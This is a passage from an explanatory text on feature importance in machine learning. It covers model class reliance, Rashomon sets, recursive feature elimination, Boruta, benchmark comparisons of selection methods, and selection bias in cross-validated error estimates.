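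| Features | Reliance of the reference model | Range among good models | 95% interval for the range | Error ratio after retraining without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 | 0.94 |
| Age, priors and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 | 1.87 |

In these data, scrambling race and sex therefore raises the error of a good model in this class by at most 56%. Retraining without them slightly reduced the error. But neither that result nor the reference model's score of 1.09 rules out an equally good model that relies on race and sex much more. The two ranges don't overlap, although their 95% intervals do slightly.

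These results apply to COMPAS only if the class contains at least one good model that relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on proxies missing from the data. The class doesn't have to contain the COMPAS formula itself. Fisher and colleagues make the same assumption for age, priors and charge. Outsiders can't check either assumption directly. The limit on the models' complexity also kept reliance on age, priors and charge from exceeding 3.61, even for inaccurate models, so COMPAS could rely on these features more than the range suggests.

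The result is also weaker evidence about racial bias than it may seem. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that the number of prior offenses can act as a proxy for race if police arrest some groups more often for the same behavior. Any influence of race through prior offenses counts toward the second group of features. The team also scrambled race and sex together, so the range doesn't separate the two.

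### Which features can replace each other

A separate range for each feature does not show how the features trade off. In the near-duplicate example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same wide range, but a good model that relies heavily on one relies little on the other. In *Variable Importance Clouds*, Dong and Rudin (2020) record the importances of all features for each good model. Each model is a point with one coordinate per feature, and the points form the cloud. Plotting two features at a time shows whether one can replace the other. If it can, the edge of the cloud slopes downward.

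They applied the method to 7,214 Broward County defendants, this time predicting whether each person reoffended within two years. Among good logistic regressions, reliance on race ranged from 1 to about 1.05 and reliance on prior offenses from about 1 to 1.13. When reliance on race was near its maximum, reliance on prior offenses was only 1.025 to 1.075. Race tended to matter only in models that relied less on prior offenses.

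Dong and Rudin criticize the news organization ProPublica for concluding that COMPAS depended on race because a linear model of its scores did. Another model might explain the scores equally well without race. This is a valid objection to the inference, but a good model without race wouldn't show that COMPAS ignores race either.

A cloud can also help an analyst choose a model. In survey data on whether drivers would accept a coffee-shop coupon, Dong and Rudin distrusted the answers about having no urgent place to go. The most accurate logistic regression had a reliance of 1.10 on that feature. They found another model with a reliance of 1.06 and a loss about 3% higher. It compensated by relying slightly more on several other features, such as driving with friends.

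### How stable is the set of good models?

Ranges and clouds describe the good models for one dataset, and a slightly different sample can produce a very different set of good models. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, resampled one simulated dataset of 124 rows 500 times. The number of good decision trees varied from ten to more than ten thousand. The importance of one feature, measured as a difference so that zero means no importance, ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another. An analyst who had only the first resample would conclude that a good model need not rely on the feature, while an analyst who had only the second would conclude that every good model does.

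Their method averages over resamples:

1. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the original rows, with replacement.
2. Find every good model for it.
3. Compute the feature's importance in each of these models.
4. For each value *k*, record the share of the models in which the importance is at most *k*.
5. Repeat with new draws and average the shares.

The result is a distribution of importance instead of a range. Each resample has equal weight no matter how many good models it produces, so a model that performs well in many resamples counts for more. At 95% confidence, 738 resamples are enough to put each averaged share within 0.05 of its long-run value.

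The team tested the method on four simulated formulas. It separated useful from useless features perfectly, as did four other methods, including ordinary permutation importance in random forests with the median taken over 500 resamples. It was better than the others at estimating the size of the importance. Its intervals from a single training set contained the true formula's importance in new datasets 95% of the time, while each competing method almost always missed it for at least one feature. Its intervals were also more consistent across independent datasets. On noisy data, their median overlap was 0.69 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with less than 0.55 for model class reliance and clouds. The simulations don't build in strong correlations, so they provide little evidence about near-duplicates.

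In a study of HIV, researchers used 100 measurements from each of 14,614 infected cells to predict whether a cell had a high viral load. The gene LINC00486 ranked first, with an importance above zero in 78.4% of the averaged distribution. Model class reliance was inconclusive because its range included zero in 96.2% of resamples, but a single good tree that doesn't use the gene is enough to bring the range down to zero. The 78.4% is a share of good trees that counts each tree in a resample equally, though many may be minor variants of one another. The result is a reason to run an experiment on the gene, but 78.4% is not the probability that the gene affects HIV.

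The method needs a full list of good models, which researchers can compute for only a few classes, mainly small decision trees and linear models. Later work suggests that a shorter list may often be enough. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares feature rankings from the best tree, the best 100 trees and a set of at least 10,000, scoring each feature by leaving it out. Kendall's tau measures the agreement between rankings, with 1 for identical order, 0 for no relation and −1 for reverse order. On the "bank" dataset, the best tree's ranking had a tau of −0.22 with that of the large set, while the ranking from 100 trees reached 0.64. On "diabetes", the best tree's ranking reached 0.71.

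*From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) collects the 1,000 best logistic regressions it found for a simulated dataset with 1,000 features and strong correlations. Feature 599 appeared in place of the correct feature, 600, but the two had similar importance across the collection. The best model alone would not have shown that they were nearly interchangeable.

### Averaging models or averaging scores

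An analyst with ten good models can compute a feature's importance in each model and average the results, or average the models' predictions and compute the feature's importance in the combined model. The Breiman-Cutler version of MDA takes the first approach, scoring each tree separately, while the Ishwaran-Kogalur version takes the second, scoring the trees' averaged predictions.

*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) shows that for leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), it is better to combine the models before computing the score than to average their separate scores. A LOCO score compares two separately trained models, so errors from imperfect training carry over into the score. Averaging the models' predictions lets some of their mistakes cancel, while averaging ten scores doesn't remove those errors. In the paper's analysis, combining the models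 multiplies the main part of the score's error by $\rho + (1-\rho)/B$, where *B* is the number of models and $\rho$ is the correlation between their outputs. For ten models with a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.55. Simulations with three standard formulas confirmed the advantage for LOCO and for SAGE, a score related to SHAP values.

They also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants of the UK Biobank, a British health study. The combined model explained 62% of the variance, compared with an average of 54% for its ten members. Two proteins with known links to insulin and body fat stood out clearly in its LOCO scores, but their averaged scores were barely distinguishable from zero.

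In the simulations, however, combining models barely improved permutation importance, even though the combined models predicted much better. Paillard and colleagues explain that the same model makes the predictions before and after the shuffle, so most of its error cancels when the two results are subtracted. Their advice therefore matters mainly for scores such as LOCO and SAGE.

Strongly correlated features are probably an exception. The cancellation requires a model to be about as wrong on shuffled rows as on real ones, and near-duplicate features prevent this. In the earlier example, the models $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ give $x_1$ importances of 7.96 and 0, which average 3.98. Averaging their predictions gives the true formula, $x_1 + x_2$, whose score for $x_1$ is 2. The correlations in the three simulations were at most 0.3, too low to reveal this difference. But the combined model is only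 one model, and its score doesn't show how widely good models disagree.

### Importance in weak models

All these comparisons use models that predict well. The scikit-learn developers advise checking how well a model predicts on held-out data, or preferably by cross-validation, before computing importances. But if a model predicts poorly only because the data lack important features, its ranking of the available features might still be sound.

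In *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data*, Lee, Baruzzo and colleagues (2024) weakened random forests by removing either rows or features, then checked whether the remaining features kept their original order of importance. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. In simulations with 20 independent features and 10,000 rows, removing the strongest features left the order of the others stable even at an AUC of 0.6 to 0.7. Removing rows disrupted the order, and the disruption grew rapidly once the AUC fell below about 0.8.

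On six biomedical datasets, the difference between removing rows and removing features was statistically significant in only two, and in opposite directions. Correlation between features is a likely reason, since removing a feature can shift its importance to a near-duplicate and change the ranking of the rest. When the team first deleted correlated features, removing features generally did less damage than removing rows.

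Lee and colleagues report impurity-based importance values, so their study is only indirect evidence about permutation importance. Its practical suggestion still seems sensible. If accuracy barely changes when an analyst removes a modest share of the rows, the weak performance probably comes from missing features, and the ranking deserves more trust than if accuracy is still rising with more data.

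### Choices that the data can't settle

No rule determines how much extra error a model can have and still count as good. Fisher and colleagues used about 10% for COMPAS, and Dong and Rudin used 5% in their illustrations for linear models. In the near-duplicate example, raising the margin from 0.5% to 2% lowered the bottom of the range from 1.50 to 1.00, so the feature went from being necessary for every good model to being unnecessary for some. Reporting the range for several margins would show whether a conclusion depends on the choice of margin.

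The class of models matters as much. If the weights in the near-duplicate example could not be negative, the top of the range at a margin of 0.05 would fall from 13.61 to 8.80. In Dong and Rudin's reoffending data, gender was the least important of the four plotted features in logistic regressions, but more important than age in decision trees. Part of that difference may come from the loss function, since they scored the trees by misclassification and the regressions by logistic loss.

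A model class that is too simple can also produce a range that misses the true value. Fisher and colleagues simulated outcomes from a curved formula but allowed only straight-line models. Their 95% intervals contained the formula's own reliance often enough when the curvature was mild or moderate, but not when it was strong. More data generally made the failure worse, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong values. The method was still more robust than resampling a single linear model, but its intervals were two to four times as wide.

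Features missing from the data can also make importance misleading. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from credit data. The share of a borrower's accounts that carry a balance looks important for predicting default when it is the only feature. Once the models include other features, its importance can be as low as zero in some of the equally accurate models.

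An analyst can allow for unrecorded features by enlarging the set of good models. If a missing feature is held at one value, the true prediction rule depends only on the recorded features, so each possible value gives one such rule. If the model class contains all these rules and the analyst can set an upper limit on their error, the Rashomon set with that limit includes them all. The limit must come from knowledge of the subject, because the recorded data can't show how much the missing features matter. Permutation importance needs a further adjustment because it depends on the data's distribution as well as the rule.

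## Why and how models are retrained on the top-ranked features

In top-*k* retraining, an analyst ranks a model's features by importance, keeps the *k* highest and trains a new model on only those. The practice is common in medicine and genomics, where a dataset can have thousands of features.

### Reasons for using fewer features

One reason to retrain a model on its top-ranked features is that the full set can be too expensive to measure. *A multidimensional clinical prediction model for early screening of recurrent spontaneous abortion* (2026) describes its full set of clotting, immune and hormone markers as too complex and expensive for screening, and reduces it to six predictors. *Organ-specific proteomic aging clocks predict disease and longevity across diverse populations* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) says that many models that estimate biological age from blood need measurements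 of hundreds of proteins, which limits their use in clinics.

Smaller models also need less computing. Khazane, Saad-Falco and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Embedding Pruning for Large-Scale Recommendation Models*, describe a related method at Meta for models with roughly 400 to 1,000 categorical features. The method gives the least important features less memory instead of deleting them. Scoring the features by shuffling lengthened training by 4% to 11%, and the memory savings let one model train on 80 processors instead of 112.

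Overfitting is a concern when a table has more features than rows. *Random Forests: some methodological insights* (Genuer, Poggi and Tuleau, 2008) uses a prostate cancer dataset with 102 rows and 6,033 genes. If 6,033 features were independent of each other and unrelated to the outcome, at least one would still usually have a correlation with it stronger than 0.35 in a sample of 102 rows, and a flexible model could fit that feature as if it were a real predictor. Random forests have another problem, because each split can use only a random subset of the features, typically 22 out of 500. If only six of the 500 matter, about three splits in four have none of the six available.

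The last reason is readability. *SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that predicts biological outcomes from DNA and RNA sequences. The system reduces every model to ten features so that a biologist can follow how the model reaches its predictions.

### Choosing how many to keep

Hüppi, Langer and Vieira (*Predicting Continuous Cognitive Decline*, 2026) trained random forests to predict how fast people's scores on two dementia assessments would worsen. They used 35 features from brain scans and 48 others, such as age, test results and genetic risk. They ranked all 83 by permutation importance in one group of patients, kept the top 15 because further features added little, and tested a model retrained on those 15 in a separate group. The retrained model was nearly as accurate as the full one, which they attribute to redundancy among the features. The 68 discarded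 features therefore aren't necessarily irrelevant, since many may repeat information in the 15.

Other developers choose *k* by plotting accuracy against the number of features. In *Machine learning approaches to predict hip fracture incidence* (2026), the AUC was 0.977 with all 34 features, 0.960 with nine and 0.762 with four, so the developers kept nine. Specificity, the share of negative cases that the model classifies correctly, fell more than the AUC, from 0.96 with 34 features to 0.87 with nine.

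The curve often has no obvious bend. For a model of blood clots caused by catheters, *Machine learning prediction of PICC-associated thrombotic complications in critically ill patients* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.809 with 29 features, 0.773 with the top 15 and 0.745 with the top five. The choice of *k* then depends on how much accuracy users are willing to give up.

A significance test can make the choice of feature set look more objective than it is. *Prognostic evaluation of boys with posterior urethral valves* (2026) split its data into five parts, tested each model on every part in turn, and kept the larger set of features only if a Wilcoxon test found it significantly better. But with five pairs of results, the exact two-sided test can't give a p-value below 2/32, or 0.0625. At the usual 5% level, the rule would therefore always pick the smaller set.

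### The smallest set and the full set

Like Bénard and colleagues, Genuer and colleagues separate two aims. For prediction, the analyst wants a small set of features that predicts the outcome well, with only one of any two near-duplicates. For interpretation, the analyst wants every feature strongly related to the outcome, including near-duplicates.

Díaz-Uriarte and Alvarez de Andrés (2005), in *Variable selection from random forests*, had already drawn this distinction for genes. A diagnostic test should use as few genes as possible, while researchers looking for genes to study further should keep the correlated ones too. Genuer and Poggi (2016), in *Arbres CART et Forêts aléatoires, Importance et sélection de variables*, make the same point about brain scans, where each feature is one small volume of the brain and finding all the relevant volumes reveals whole regions.

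*Feature Selection with the Boruta Package* (Kursa and Rudnicki, 2010) calls these the minimal-optimal and all-relevant problems. It describes the all-relevant problem as harder, because removing a relevant feature doesn't always reduce accuracy.

The package's manual, Kursa and Rudnicki's *Wrapper Algorithm for All Relevant Feature Selection* (2026), illustrates the difference with a small dataset. The outcome is true when exactly one of two features, A and B, is true. The table also contains "A or B", "A and B", "not A" and three irrelevant features. Five features are relevant, but any one of three pairs is enough to predict the outcome perfectly: A with B, "not A" with B, or "A or B" with "A and B". A method that looks for the smallest set will return one of these pairs, and its output won't show that the other two exist.

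Genuer and colleagues propose a procedure with a separate result for each aim:

1. Train 50 forests, average each feature's permutation importance, and discard features below a threshold based on how much the scores vary between forests.
2. For interpretation, train forests on the top feature, then the top two, and so on. Keep the smallest set whose out-of-bag error is close to the lowest.
3. For prediction, go through that set again from the top and add a feature only if it lowers the error by more than a noise feature typically would.

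On the prostate data, this reduced 6,033 genes to nine for interpretation and six for prediction. The interpretation set was less stable, with nine genes in two of five repeats on the same data and 25 in the other three.

The procedure works better for prediction than for interpretation. In one simulation, the outcome depended on six features, and the team added ten near-copies of each of two of them. The set for prediction had four features, with at most one copy of each original. The set for interpretation should have included all 26 relevant features, but it had only ten. The ranking placed all 26 ahead of the noise, but step 2 dropped the missing features because it selects by prediction error, which a near-copy rarely reduces. Kursa and Rudnicki describe this difficulty.

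### Thresholds and static rankings

The simplest methods keep a fixed number of features or every feature whose importance score is above a threshold. An example in *Permutation Importance*, a documentation page for the Python library ELI5, keeps the features that improve accuracy by at least 0.05. According to the same page, correlated features can all have low scores. This happens with the breast cancer data in scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*. A random forest predicts the diagnosis with 97% accuracy, but shuffling any one feature in the training data lowers accuracy by at most 0.012, so a threshold of 0.05 would remove every feature.

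Backward removal with a static ranking avoids a preset threshold by testing sets of many sizes:

1. Train a model on all the features and rank them.
2. Remove the lowest-ranked feature, or several at once.
3. Train a new model on the rest and record its error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, always following the original ranking, and then choose a set from the recorded errors.

Removing several features at a time saves a lot of computation. Díaz-Uriarte and Alvarez de Andrés remove the lowest-ranked 20% of the remaining features at each step, so going from 6,033 genes to two takes about 36 steps.

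### Recursive feature elimination

Recursive feature elimination differs only in that the analyst ranks the remaining features again after each removal, using the new model. Guyon and colleagues introduced it for support vector machines, and Gregorutti and colleagues recommend it for random forests with correlated features. They argue that a feature's permutation importance depends on which other features are in the model, so a ranking from the full model becomes outdated as the analyst removes features.

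Ranking the features again after each removal takes more computation than ranking them once. With the general shuffling algorithm and five shuffles per feature, ranking 500 features once takes about 2,500 rounds of prediction. Removing them one at a time and ranking the rest again each time takes about 626,000 rounds.

SeqMaestro uses a schedule that limits the number of steps:

1. Fit the model and rank its features by the importance the model itself reports, such as the size of a coefficient.
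2. If any features have zero importance, drop all of them.
3. Otherwise, drop the weakest quarter if more than 30 features remain, or the single weakest if 30 or fewer remain.
4. Refit the model and repeat until ten features are left.

Removing several features at a time in the early steps reduces the number of refits from 390 to fewer than 30 when 400 features have nonzero scores. Saveliev and colleagues remove the last features one by one because people examine those steps.

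They set the number of features at ten in advance for readability, and how well this limit works depends on the data. One model predicted where the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA pauses. It started with 404 features, each recording whether a particular base occurs at a particular position, and the ten it kept were all within ten bases of the pause. Every interpretable ten-feature model for this task had an AUC between 0.92 and 0.96. In another task, the signal was spread across 200 bases. When cut to ten features, models that used only single-position features fell from an AUC of about 0.81 to 0.64, while models with features that summarized the whole stretch, such as counts of a base pair, kept their accuracy.

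### How a static ranking goes wrong

Gregorutti and colleagues illustrate the value of ranking again with the six-feature example from earlier. The correlated features $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have a covariance of 0.7 with the outcome but score only 0.27 in the full model, because they share their effect. The four independent features each have a covariance of 0.6 and score 0.72.

Both procedures first remove one of the pair, say $x_2$. In the retrained model, $x_1$ no longer shares its effect with $x_2$, so its coefficient rises to 0.7 and its score to 2 × 0.7² = 0.98, making it the most important feature. Recursive elimination ranks the features again after retraining, so it next removes one of the independent features. Elimination by a static ranking removes $x_1$ next, because $x_1$ is still last in the original ranking.

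The table shows the mean squared error of the best linear model at each size. The outcome has a variance of 2, so a model with no features would have an error of 2.

| Features kept | Error, static ranking | Error, recursive elimination |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 1.64 | 1.51 |

With four or fewer features, the static ranking gives an error 0.13 higher, because it drops $x_1$, which explains 0.49 of the variance, and keeps an independent feature that explains 0.36. With five features the errors are the same, so the choice of procedure matters only if the analyst wants a small model.

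Removing features in batches can bring the problem back. Suppose a table has 40 features. Ten of them have correlations of 0.9 with each other and a covariance of 0.7 with the outcome, while the other 30 are independent and have a covariance of 0.1 with the outcome. By the formula for correlated groups, each of the ten scores 0.012, compared with 0.02 for each of the 30. An analyst who drops the weakest quarter deletes the whole group before any of its members can rise in the ranking. Removing one feature at a time and re-ranking the rest each time would eliminate only three of the ten at first. The other seven would then score 0.024 each, more than the independent features, which would be removed next. The last feature left would be one of the ten, with a score of 0.98.

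### Boruta's comparison with shuffled copies

Boruta, the R package by Kursa and Rudnicki, addresses the all-relevant problem. It doesn't need a preset *k*, because it compares each feature with columns that are useless by construction:

1. Add a shuffled copy of every feature to the table.
2. Train a random forest on the enlarged table and compute each column's permutation importance, divided by its spread across the trees.
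3. Record a hit for each real feature that scores higher than the best shuffled copy.
4. Repeat with fresh copies. Confirm a feature once it beats the best copy significantly more often than not, and delete it once it loses significantly more often than not.
5. Stop when every feature has a decision or the number of forests reaches a limit.

According to the 2026 manual, the default limit is 100 forests, and any undecided features get the label "tentative".

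Kursa and Rudnicki tested Boruta on an artificial dataset with 2,000 rows and 500 features. Five features determine the outcome, 15 are combinations of those five, and 480 are noise. Boruta confirmed 20 features and rejected 480, whereas a method that looks for the smallest set would probably have left out the 15 combinations.

Boruta can confirm a feature as relevant even if it adds no information of its own. Shuffling a copy breaks its links with the other features as well as with the outcome, so the original can score higher than the shuffled copies because of those links. In the twelve-feature simulation by Strobl and her co-authors, $x_4$ has no effect on the outcome but has a correlation of 0.78 with it, through $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. Boruta would probably confirm $x_4$, which is correct for the all-relevant problem because $x_4$ would help a model that lacked the other three.

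Wang and colleagues used Boruta with gradient-boosted trees, another kind of tree-based model, to predict people's ages from 2,916 blood proteins. Boruta selected 240 proteins, and the predicted ages correlated with real ages at 0.94 in UK Biobank test data. Because 240 proteins are too many for routine clinical use, the team then developed smaller panels, moving from the second aim to the first.

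### Grouping correlated features first

An analyst can also deal with near-duplicates before computing any importance scores. The scikit-learn example does this for the breast cancer data:

1. Compute the rank correlation between every pair of features.
2. Group features with strong correlations, positive or negative, into clusters.
3. Choose a cutoff for how similar the features in a cluster must be.
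4. Keep one feature from each cluster and train a new forest.

The new forest also has an accuracy of 97%. In the example, the cutoff is chosen by eye, and the feature kept from each cluster is whichever comes first in the table. That is adequate for prediction if the features in a cluster are nearly interchangeable, but it doesn't show which of them matters most.

*Urinary volatilomics using liquid-liquid extraction and gas chromatography-mass spectrometry (GC-MS)* (2026) describes a urine test for bladder cancer whose developers used a stricter correlation cutoff before recursive elimination. They began with 916 chemical signals, more than they had samples. Whenever two signals had a correlation above 0.98, they kept the one with the higher variance, which left 765. They reasoned that a signal with a wider range might distinguish patients better. But variance depends on the scale of measurement,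 and they hadn't rescaled the data, so the rule may favor the stronger signal.

The analyst needs to record each cluster's members for interpretation. Saveliev and colleagues repeat their selection on 100 random halves of the data and count how often each feature, and each cluster, appears among the ten selected. If each selection includes only one of two near-duplicates, each feature may appear in only 50 of the 100 selections and look unreliable, even though their cluster appears in all 100.

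## Experiments on the accuracy of the reduced model

The six-feature example compared static and recursive elimination for the best possible linear model. Gregorutti and colleagues made the same comparison with trained forests, in five simulations and on a set of satellite images. Other researchers have since compared selection methods on hundreds of public datasets. But many published error rates for reduced models are too low, because researchers chose the features using the same rows they later tested on.

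### Five simulations of static and recursive elimination

In each simulation, Gregorutti and colleagues generated training data, removed features by a static ranking or by recursive elimination, and measured the error of the reduced forests on newly generated rows. They repeated this 100 times. The static ranking averaged the scores of 20 forests of 1,000 trees each, so chance variation in a single forest can't explain its failures.

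The table gives the average errors for the number of features with the lowest out-of-bag error and for five features. The error is the share of wrong predictions, except in the last row, where it is the mean squared error for an outcome with a variance of 1.

| Useful features | Rows | All features | Best size, static | Best size, recursive | Five features, static | Five features, recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
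| Six, weakly correlated | 100 | 200 | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| Two blocks of 100 noisy copies | 100 | 250 | 0.104 | 0.111 | 0.188 | 0.118 |
| Four blocks of 15, and ten independent | 250 | 500 | 0.165 | 0.166 | 0.270 | 0.206 |
| One in each of 20 blocks of 40 | 100 | 800 | 0.414 | 0.437 | 0.463 | 0.463 |
| Four blocks of 5 and two of 15 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.490 | 0.493 | 0.778 | 0.681 |

The two procedures reach similar lowest errors, but with different numbers of features. With the two blocks of noisy copies, the static ranking reached its lowest error with about 60 features, and recursive elimination with fewer than 20.

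With only five features, recursive elimination did much better than the static ranking in three of the simulations, all with blocks of useful, highly correlated features. The formula for correlated groups explains the result in the last row. Every useful feature there has a covariance of 0.3 with the outcome and a correlation of 0.9 with the rest of its block. A feature in a block of five therefore scores 0.0085, and one in a block of 15 scores 0.0010. The static ranking puts all 20 features from the small blocks ahead of those from the large blocks, so a five-feature model can use at most four of the six blocks. Even an ideal linear model would then have an error of at least 0.64, compared with 0.55 if it used one feature from each of five blocks. The forests' errors were higher than these limits but in the same order.

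When the six useful features were only weakly correlated, the static ranking did slightly better than recursive elimination with five features. But with two features, Gregorutti and colleagues report an error of 0.23 for the static ranking and 0.042 for recursive elimination. This gap may come from the design, in which features 1 to 3 carry a signal in about 70% of rows and features 4 to 6 in about 30%. If the second group is informative exactly where the first is not, features 3 and 6 make an excellent pair. The static ranking typically began with features 3 and 2, which would both be useless in the same rows.

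The tie in the simulation with 20 blocks is not very informative, because both procedures did little better than guessing. The printed formula would also put almost every row in one class, so the simulation must have used a slightly different one. But the simulation did reveal a problem with out-of-bag error, which made recursive elimination look better when separate validation rows showed no real difference. Recursive elimination uses the out-of-bag rows at every step to decide which features to keep, so it tends to keep features that predicted those rows well by chance.

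### Satellite images and drug molecules

The Landsat data contain 4,435 training rows, each describing a square of nine pixels in a satellite image. The 36 features are the brightness of each pixel in four spectral bands, and the task is to identify the type of land in the central pixel, such as red soil or a cotton crop. With five features, the forest's error was 0.13 after recursive elimination and 0.48 after elimination by a static ranking. Gregorutti and colleagues got the same two figures whether they measured error on out-of-bag rows or on a held-out third of the data.

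In 100 runs, the static ranking never kept any of the nine third-band features among its last ten. Recursive elimination kept one of them, the central pixel's value, among its last ten in 54 runs.

Neighboring pixels usually show the same type of land, so the nine readings in a band are highly correlated and lower one another's scores, like the pair in the six-feature example. This happens in all four bands, so it can't by itself explain why only one is dropped. The third band probably also overlaps with another band, since two of the four are in the near infrared, and this would lower its scores further. Because the static ranking never updates those scores, it discards the whole band while keeping several similar readings from the others. The top five may have been even less varied than the top ten, which would help explain the high error of 0.48.

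Svetnik and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2004, when they used forests to predict the activity of pharmaceutical molecules. According to caret's *Recursive Feature Elimination*, a guide to an R package for training models, they found that ranking the features again at every step made the forests less accurate. Gregorutti and colleagues object that this result comes from one real dataset and that the study didn't consider correlation. Their objection is a good reason not to generalize from the result, but it doesn't explain why accuracy fell. One possible cause is that every ranking used the same training rows, and each ranking after the first included only features that had survived the earlier ones, some of them by luck.

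The caret package follows Svetnik and colleagues. By default, its "recursive feature elimination" function for forests ranks the features only once, using the full model. A study that reports recursive elimination with caret may therefore have used a static ranking.

### Does the reduced model match the full one?

Removing features can improve accuracy when many of them are noise. The caret guide gives an example with 100 rows, five real features and 45 noise features. The table gives the root mean squared error on rows not used to rank the features.

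| Features kept | Linear regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.07 | 3.53 |
| 25 | 3.70 | 3.36 |
| 10 | 3.25 | 3.06 |
| 5 | 2.95 | 2.86 |
| 4 | 2.89 | 2.70 |
| 3 | 3.07 | 3.16 |
| 1 | 3.95 | 4.67 |

Keeping four of the 50 features lowered the error by 29% for the regression and by 24% for the forest. The regression gained more because it gives every noise feature a coefficient, whereas a forest can mostly avoid splitting on noise. With only one feature, the forest's error was much higher than with all 50, while the regression's was still slightly lower.

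On real data, the gains are usually smaller. O’Connell, Jaeger and colleagues (2025), in *A comparison of random forest variable selection methods for regression modeling*, tested 13 methods on 59 public datasets with numerical outcomes. The datasets had a median of 534 rows and 22 features. They split each dataset 20 times, selected features on the training part and measured the share of variance explained (R²) on the rest. They trained both standard forests and oblique forests, in which a tree can split on a weighted combination of features.

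| Selection method | Average share of features removed | R², standard forest | R², oblique forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| caret | 47% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Jiang | 64% | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| aorsf-Permutation | 55% | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| VSURF | 76% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Boruta | 46% | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Svetnik | 69% | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| rfvimptest | 92% | 0.22 | 0.27 |

In standard forests, 11 of the 13 methods had a higher average R² than no selection, though most gained only 0.01 or 0.02. One method made no difference, but it removed only about 1% of the features. Rfvimptest, a strict significance test, was the one clear failure. It selected no features in 380 of 1,180 runs, and in those runs the team kept the single most important feature. VSURF, which implements the procedure by Genuer and colleagues, removed three-quarters of the features without lowering average R². These averages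 over datasets don't show how many individual datasets lost accuracy.

The benchmark also gives some indirect evidence on static and recursive elimination. Gregorutti and colleagues classify Svetnik's method as static and Jiang's as recursive, and Jiang's did slightly better. But caret did best in standard forests, apparently with its default static ranking. The three methods also differ in other ways, such as the number of trees and the rule for choosing a size. Ranking the features again during elimination seems to matter little for datasets of this kind. Gregorutti and colleagues found large differences, but those came from blocks of correlated features and very small models.

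In the 13 datasets with fewer than ten rows per feature, oblique forests had a median R² more than 0.02 higher than standard forests after selection by the best methods. In the other datasets, the difference was less than 0.01.

*A comparison of random forest variable selection methods for classification prediction modeling* (Speiser, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared methods on 311 datasets. For classification, it recommends VSURF or Jiang's method for most datasets. Boruta and varSelRF, the software by Díaz-Uriarte and Alvarez de Andrés, performed well on datasets with more than 50 features.

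When data have far more features than rows, as genomic data do, a model retrained on very few features can be less accurate than one retrained on more. Degenhardt, Seifert and Szymczak (2017), in *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets*, compared recursive elimination with five methods that try to keep every relevant feature, including Boruta. They tested each reduced forest on a separate dataset. In simulations with 200 people and 12,592 genes, forests built from the larger sets made no errors, while those built from recursive elimination's smaller sets made a few. When the task was to predict the sex of newborns from 21,761 chemical marks on DNA, recursive elimination kept only two marks and had a higher error than the other methods, whose errors were all below 1%. All the methods had similar errors in predicting a subtype of breast cancer.

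Part of this loss comes from Degenhardt and colleagues' stopping rule, which let recursive elimination choose a smaller set of features if its error was at most 10% above the lowest error reached. They also didn't compare the reduced forests with forests trained on all the features, so their study shows how much accuracy is lost by choosing a smaller set over a larger one, but not how much is lost by selecting features at all.

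A reduced model can keep its accuracy even if the ranking didn't find the best features. A textbook chapter also titled *Recursive Feature Elimination* describes data on Parkinson's disease in which many features are correlated. Forests performed about equally well over a wide range of feature-set sizes, until relevant features began to be removed. One analysis ranked features by how well each predicted the disease alone. The top 128 gave an AUC of about 0.786, which was better than only 32 of 100 random sets of the same size. When a reduced model keeps its accuracy, an analyst should therefore check whether random sets of features perform as well.

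### How selection bias arises

All these comparisons require rows that were not used to choose the features. Otherwise, a reduced model can appear accurate even when every feature is noise.

Suppose a table has 50 patients, half of them ill, and 5,000 columns of random numbers. No rule based on these columns can have an error rate below 50% on new patients. An analyst keeps the ten columns most strongly correlated with illness. By chance alone, these ten will typically have correlations of about 0.43 to 0.50, positive or negative.

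The analyst then puts the ten columns on a common scale, reverses the sign of those with negative correlations and adds them up. A patient with a sum above zero counts as ill. The analyst tests the rule by cross-validation, dividing the patients into ten groups (folds), training on nine and testing on the tenth, and repeating this until each fold has been the test set once.

The test is unfair because the columns were chosen using data from the patients each model is tested on, even though the model trains without them. Across all 50 patients, the sum averages about 4.6 for the ill and −4.6 for the healthy, with a standard deviation of about 2.8 within each group. Only about 5% of patients therefore fall on the wrong side of zero, and the cross-validation error is close to that figure.

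If the analyst instead chooses the ten columns again for each fold, using only the 45 training patients, the columns will still match illness in those 45 but have no relation to it in the other five, so the average error will be about 50%.

The bias depends on the number of features relative to the number of rows. With 1,900 rows and 18 noise features, the strongest noise feature will typically have a correlation of only about 0.05 with the outcome, so selection causes little bias.

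### Two cancer datasets re-analyzed

Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, showed that this mistake had affected prominent results in cancer research. Several teams had reported that two or three genes could identify a tumor with almost no errors. Ambroise and McLachlan re-analyzed two of the datasets. One had 2,000 genes measured in 62 colon tissue samples, 40 of them tumors. The other had 7,129 genes measured in 72 samples from two types of leukemia.

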